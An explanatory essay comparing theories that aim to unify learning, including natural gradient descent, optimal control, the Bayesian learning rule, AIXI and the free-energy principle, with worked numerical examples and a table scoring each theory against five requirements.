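In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) argued that neuroscientists need to understand the nervous system at four "nearly independent" levels. Marr later reduced these to three, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply them to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices, and the total must not depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it might work in decimal or binary. At the implementation level, it might use gears or a chip.

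Learning has the same three levels:

| Level | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the problem, and what would be the ideal solution? | Lower a loss; revise beliefs by the laws of probability |
| Algorithmic | What procedure approximates the solution? | Gradient descent with backpropagation; predictive coding; evolution strategies |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry it out? | Dendrites and calcium-sensitive enzymes; graphics chips |

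Two answers in the same row may conflict, but answers in different rows can all be true. Evidence about one level may also be irrelevant to another. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction based only on language models' training task, which is to predict the next token. The models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if that ought to make no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29. Any learning rule that reached a similar loss on the same text would presumably have left the same bias, so the result is not evidence for or against backpropagation.

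Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that it was time to reconnect the levels of understanding and that a good theory should make predictions at several of them. He also wanted to add learning and evolution as levels above the other three. Keith Nishihara replied that learning already has three levels of its own, which seems a more useful way to sort the theories here. In the same paper, Poggio, who later worked on the MIT group's two-signal rule, dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction". Nobody had explained what they should compute or why. Engineers made them work anyway, so people can build a learner without a theory at the computational level, though they need one to understand it.

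### Every improvement is gradient descent in some metric

The steepest direction is the one that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. Natural gradient descent measures it with a metric, a matrix M that can differ from one setting of the weights to the next:

squared length of a step d = d · (M × d)

M has to be symmetric, and every step other than zero must have a positive length. The steepest update is then

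update = M⁻¹ × negative gradient

In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved that any rule that lowers a loss is natural gradient descent under some metric, provided the weights change continuously or in small enough steps.

Write y for the negative gradient and g for the update. A small step along g lowers the loss in proportion to y · g, so this number is positive for a rule that is making progress. Now build the matrix

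M = (y × yᵀ) / (y · g) + I − (g × gᵀ) / (g · g)

where I leaves every vector unchanged, and y × yᵀ is the table of products of y's entries with one another.

M turns g into y, because its first term gives y × (y · g) / (y · g), which is y, and the other two give g − g, which is zero. M is also symmetric, because each of its terms is. Every nonzero step x has a positive length under M. The first term contributes (y · x)² / (y · g), which is never negative. The other two contribute the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to g, which is zero only if x lies along g. In that case y · x is not zero, so the first term is positive. Since M × g = y, we have g = M⁻¹ × y, which is natural gradient descent.

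Suppose the negative gradient is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the loss at this point, but the rule changes both weights by 1, making the update (1, 1). The formula gives a metric with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying this metric by the update gives (1.5 − 0.5, −0.5 + 0.5) = (1, 0), which is the negative gradient.

The metric stretches some directions more than others. Its largest and smallest stretching factors are about 1.71 and 0.29, and their ratio, the condition number, is about 5.8. Ordinary distance has a condition number of 1. Shoji and colleagues show that the lowest condition number any metric can achieve depends only on the angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient:

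lowest condition number = (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|)

Here the angle is 45 degrees, and the formula also gives 5.8, so no other metric would do with less distortion.

This number describes how far a rule strays from the gradient. In the two-weight chain with random feedback of b = 1, the first update was about 12.5 degrees off the gradient direction, which gives a condition number of about 1.55. With b = −1, the first update raised the loss, so no metric fits it. Shoji and colleagues allow for such setbacks by averaging the loss over a window of time. In this case the loss had dropped below its starting value by the thirteenth round, so a window of that length would be long enough, but one has to see the run to know what length it needs.

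### A metric built after the fact

Shoji and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no new learning rule. They also write that their results support the idea that the gradient is "fundamental to all learning processes", which is more than the proof supports. The formula for M contains g, so building the metric requires knowing the update first. If the rule had moved the second weight the opposite way, changing the weights by (1, −1), the metric would have had rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the theorem would still have held.

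Random trial and error also qualifies, because any small change it keeps for lowering the loss is a step of natural gradient descent in some metric, even though nothing has computed a gradient. In a network with a billion weights, a typical change that lowers the loss is so nearly perpendicular to the gradient that the metric's condition number is around four billion. A theorem that covers both backpropagation and random trial and error can't explain why backpropagation needs so much less computation.

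Surace, Pfister and colleagues had already warned neuroscientists about this freedom to choose a metric in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018). A metric for n quantities has n(n + 1)/2 entries to choose, and each entry can vary with the values of those quantities. For the digit-reading network, which has 13,002 weights and biases, this means choosing about 84.5 million functions.

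Even the plain gradient depends on an implicit choice of metric. In one of their examples, the loss is (x − 1)² and x starts at 2. Following the slope changes x at a rate of −2. If we describe the same quantity by its square root and follow the slope of that, x changes at a rate of −16. Only the description has changed, but the predicted speed is eight times as high. With several quantities, the direction can change as well. This problem arises for synapses because their strength depends on both the chance that they release a chemical signal and the size of the response, which have different units.

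The remedy is to choose the metric in advance. Surace and colleagues suggest basing it on the energy a synapse uses to change, or on Weber's law, under which changes of the same relative size count as equal. Under Weber's law, a synapse's update for a given gradient would be proportional to the square of its strength, so a synapse twice as strong should change four times as much. An experiment could test this prediction. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) similarly relates a local rule to gradient descent under ordinary distance and under a standard metric for probabilities, neither of which was built from the rule.

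Assuming that the metric stays constant would already rule out some pairs of updates. In the example above, a gradient on the first weight alone moved the second weight by 1. Because a metric is symmetric, an equal gradient on the second weight alone would have to move the first weight by 1. If the first weight moved by 2 instead, no constant metric could account for both updates. The general theorem still holds in that case because it lets the metric change between the two measurements.

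### Learning rules as optimal plans

Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, derive rules from assumptions instead of redescribing rules that already exist. They use optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best course of action over time. A learner pays for a high loss, but it also pays for changing its weights quickly:

total cost = sum over time of [speed² / (2η) + k × loss] × e^(−γt)

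Here k sets how much the loss matters, and γ sets how heavily the learner discounts the future, so a learner with a large γ gives little weight to later outcomes.

For a single weight on a loss with curvature s, the best plan shrinks the error by a constant fraction per unit of time, at the rate

r = √(γ²/4 + η × k × s) − γ/2

With η × k equal to 1, the rates are:

| | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 4 | Ratio |
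|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient learner (γ = 10) | 0.10 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Patient learner (γ = 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope, so it corrects errors four times as fast where the curvature is four times as high. The impatient learner does almost the same, so in this account gradient descent is what a learner should do if it hardly looks ahead. The patient learner corrects errors at more even speeds and needs momentum, meaning its motion depends on its previous motion as well as the current slope. It may even let the loss rise for a while to get from a shallow valley to a deeper one.

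Other assumptions lead to other learning rules. If the penalty for changing weights is measured with a metric, the result is natural gradient descent. If weights also drift on their own, as synapses may when they decay, the best plan must account for the drift, and it may follow a spiral that is not the ordinary gradient of any function. This is consistent with Shoji and colleagues, who show that spiraling rules can be natural gradient descent. Under a metric that varies from place to place, a spiral can be a path of steepest descent.

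Vastola and colleagues also tested a new rule from the patient end of the range on handwritten digits and small photographs. It generally beat stochastic gradient descent and was no better than Adam. They point out that their definition of "optimal" leaves out memory and computation. The definition also takes as given the loss, the metric, the drift and the learner's beliefs about the loss. Someone who adjusted all four to fit each new rule would explain no more than the theorem already does.

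### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, start from uncertainty. Their learner keeps a range of plausible values for each weight rather than a single value, and it adjusts this distribution to minimize

expected loss − entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Without it, the learner would become completely certain of whichever weights had the lowest loss. The learner improves the distribution by natural gradient descent, using a standard metric for distributions. Different families of distributions lead to different algorithms.

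Take a bell curve with center m and precision S, where a high precision means a narrow curve. If the width is fixed, only m can change, and the rule becomes gradient descent on the average loss under the curve. Replacing that average with the loss at the center gives ordinary gradient descent. If the learner also adjusts the width, the rule becomes

new S = (1 − ρ) × S + ρ × curvature

new m = m − ρ × gradient / new S

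where ρ is the learning rate. Suppose a weight is at 1, its best value is 3 and the curvature is 4, so the gradient is 4 × (1 − 3) = −8. With a fixed precision of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8. With an adjustable precision and a learning rate of 1, S becomes 4 and the weight moves by 8/4 = 2, straight to its best value. This is Newton's method, which Isaac Newton's name has been attached to since long before neural networks.

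The next table compares the assumptions that lead to each algorithm. A dash means that the paper does not list a derivation.

| Algorithm | Optimal control | Bayesian learning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Impatient learner, small steps | Bell curve of fixed width |
| Newton's method | Known curvature, large steps | Bell curve of adjustable width |
| Natural gradient descent | Metric in the cost of change | Built into the rule |
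| Momentum | Planning further ahead | – |
| Adam and similar methods | Beliefs about how the slope is changing | Separate width for each weight, plus several approximations |
| Resetting little-used weights | Uncertainty about weights and tasks | – |
| Dropout, which silences random neurons during training | – | Mixture of bell curves |
| Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object from noisy measurements | – | Yes |
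| Rules that follow no ordinary gradient | Weights that drift | – |

The Bayesian list also includes ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that limits the effect of noise, and several methods for estimating probabilities. Khan and Rue "do not claim that these successful algorithms work well because" they follow from the rule. They are wise not to. Deriving Adam, for example, takes five approximations on top of the rule, and a derivation with that many adjustments is weak evidence about why Adam works.

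The two theories differ on one of the five. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Khan and Rue treat the square root as an approximation, but Vastola and colleagues derive it from long-term planning and call it "a feature rather than a bug". *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) describes IVON, a version of the Bayesian rule that omits the square root and is otherwise similar enough to Adam to train large language models. Engineers could therefore test the disagreement at full scale if they tuned both methods equally well and changed only the square root.

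Khan and Rue's theory does exclude updates that give probability to values the learner's starting beliefs ruled out, because it penalizes distance from those beliefs with a measure that then becomes infinite. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this measure with a broader class and derives algorithms the original could not produce, including some that use distributions whose probability is zero beyond a boundary. It tests these algorithms on images in up to 100 categories. The extension is useful to engineers, but each extension of this kind reduces the number of learning rules the theory excludes.

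Some unifying theories have also started to include others as special cases. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives Khan and Rue's rule as a special case of its own update. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes gradient descent, belief updating and natural selection with one law made up of a force, a metric and a bias, which includes momentum. The number of formulas of this form is unsurprising, because a freely chosen metric can fit so much.

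All these theories also take the gradient as an input. They specify how to use it, while backpropagation, feedback alignment and equilibrium propagation are ways of getting it to the right connection. So the theories are not alternatives to backpropagation, and a brain could follow the Bayesian rule and still need one of those methods.

### Ideal learners that no computer can run

Two other theories describe learning only at the computational level. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal way to predict any sequence of data. His method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and combines their predictions using these weights. A 20-bit program gets about a million times the weight of a 40-bit one. If a program can describe the source of the data, the method's total expected error over an endless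 sequence is finite, with an upper limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, also chooses actions. It uses the same weighting to predict the results of every possible plan, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. Its definition fits on one line and covers learning, memory and planning, so it is a candidate for the simple algorithm that Nielsen hoped for.

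No computer can carry it out, though, so it is not an algorithm. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. Versions that limit program length and running time exist, but each extra bit of length allowed doubles the work. The definition also depends on a choice of programming language, which matters little to prediction in the long run but can make AIXI act badly. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some languages would make AIXI keep to almost any given habit as long as the expected reward stayed high enough. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI can also stop exploring before it has found the best way to act. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI help define perfect learning, but they contain no weights, so they give no reason to expect one learning rule in a brain rather than another.

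### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed the broadest theory of all. An animal survives only if it stays in a narrow range of conditions, so its senses should seldom report anything very improbable for an animal of its kind. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. An animal can't calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce free energy, which is never smaller:

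free energy = surprise + mismatch between current beliefs and the beliefs the evidence supports

Suppose a bear thinks there is a 50% chance that a river is nearby. It would hear running water 80% of the time if there were one and 20% of the time if not. It hears water, which had a probability of 50%, so the surprise is 0.69. If the bear doesn't revise its belief, the mismatch between its belief and the evidence adds 0.22, and free energy is 0.92. Raising its belief in the river to 80% removes the mismatch. After that, it can lower free energy only by acting so that what it senses next is closer to what it expects.

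Free energy is the same quantity that Khan and Rue minimize, if the loss is a negative log probability. The free-energy principle therefore connects perception, learning and action. Models based on it explore because they choose actions that should reduce uncertainty.

Critics charge that nothing could refute the free-energy principle. An animal that avoided surprise would seem to do best in a dark, silent room. Friston and his colleagues answered that animals expect food, light and company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This answer is fair, but it relies on expectations that the theorist can choose to match whatever the animal does. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe the extreme case, a theory in which the brain's objective is to do exactly what we observe it doing. Such a theory would fit any behavior without explaining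 it.

Friston agrees that the free-energy principle itself can't be false in the ordinary sense. He compares it to Hamilton's principle in physics, which derives a system's motion from a single quantity and isn't tested by itself. He says scientists can instead test specific theories about how brains carry out the free-energy principle. Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 on rat neurons grown in a dish. The neurons received electrical pulses produced by two hidden sources and learned to respond separately to each source. A free-energy model fitted to the early responses predicted how the effective connections would change later.

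The reply successfully defends the principle but weakens it as a theory of learning. Physicists usually know the quantity that goes into Hamilton's principle from other experiments, whereas modelers often infer an animal's expectations from the behavior they want to explain. A successful prediction in a dish supports the particular model, but other principles might have produced the same model. According to *Multi state neurons* (2025), theories of the brain as a Bayesian reasoner, including Friston's, have done very well at Marr's upper two levels but have not been decisively tested at the level of neurons.

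### Five requirements

These examples suggest that a single theory of learning should exclude some learning rules that would otherwise seem reasonable. Excluding only the rules that fail to learn is too easy.

A single theory of learning should predict measurements nobody has made yet, with the metric, the expectations and any other free choices fixed beforehand. Weber's law and the constant metric above are small examples.

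A theory should also account for how much computation learning takes. In their review, García Fernández and colleagues note that full natural gradient descent must invert a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. A billion weights would need a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, so practical versions use heavy approximations. They also argue that the brain learns by noisy probing, which takes little computation per synapse. Bredenberg and Savin note that REINFORCE, a well-known rule of this kind, meets most of their biological requirements but scales badly, as other perturbation methods do.

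A single theory of learning would also have to explain the objective. Bredenberg and Savin prove that an update that lowers one loss also lowers infinitely many others, so the choice among them "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system". For example, some synapses seem to keep excitation and inhibition in balance, which could be the objective or a side effect of learning to predict sensory input. Neuroscientists could settle such questions if they could find inborn cost functions of the kind Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed.

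Finally, the theory has to cover more than changes in weights. Animals have to decide what to explore, connect an outcome with something they did much earlier, and plan. A language model that works out a code from its prompt has learned without changing any weight. In many models of learning in the brain, learning begins only after activity has settled, and Bredenberg and Savin point out that this rules out the slow internal activity that working memory depends on.

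The table scores the candidates, along with O'Reilly's account of the cortex for comparison.

| Theory | Forbids plausible rules | Predicts new measurements | Accounts for cost | Explains the objective | Covers exploration, memory and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-gradient theorem | No | No | No | No | No |
| Optimal control | Yes, once its four inputs are fixed | Few so far | No | No | Plans weight changes, not behavior |
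| Bayesian learning rule | Yes, for a given family of distributions | New algorithms, but nothing about neurons | Partly, through approximations | No | Tracks uncertainty only |
| Solomonoff induction and AIXI | Yes, as ideals | No | No | No, AIXI's reward is given | Yes, though exploration can fail |
| Free-energy principle | Only in specific models | Only in specific models | Only in specific models | Partly, through survival | Yes, in specific models |
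| O'Reilly's temporal derivative theory | Yes | Yes | Partly, untested at scale | Partly, through prediction | Partly, with help from the hippocampus |

O'Reilly's theory best meets the first two requirements because it specifies particular circuits, enzymes and a 200-millisecond cycle. Unlike the theorem, which can't be wrong, it could turn out to be wrong in several ways. But it covers only one part of the mammalian brain, and we would learn little from it about an octopus or a language model. The optimal-control and Bayesian theories are the most promising of the general ones, because each yields definite rules once someone has fixed its assumptions. No one has yet derived those assumptions from measurements of a brain.

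Most of these theories also assume that the whole system improves on a single measure, which may not be true of a brain. Bredenberg and Savin consider the possibility that the brain is a set of interacting systems whose goals only partly overlap. For example, suppose two circuits have one weight each. The first changes w1 to lower the product w1 × w2, and the second changes w2 to raise it. Each follows its own gradient exactly, but together the weights move in a circle. A loss can't keep falling along a path that returns to its starting point, so no metric turns their joint behavior into natural gradient descent. A theory of such a brain would have to explain what keeps its circuits from undoing each other's changes.
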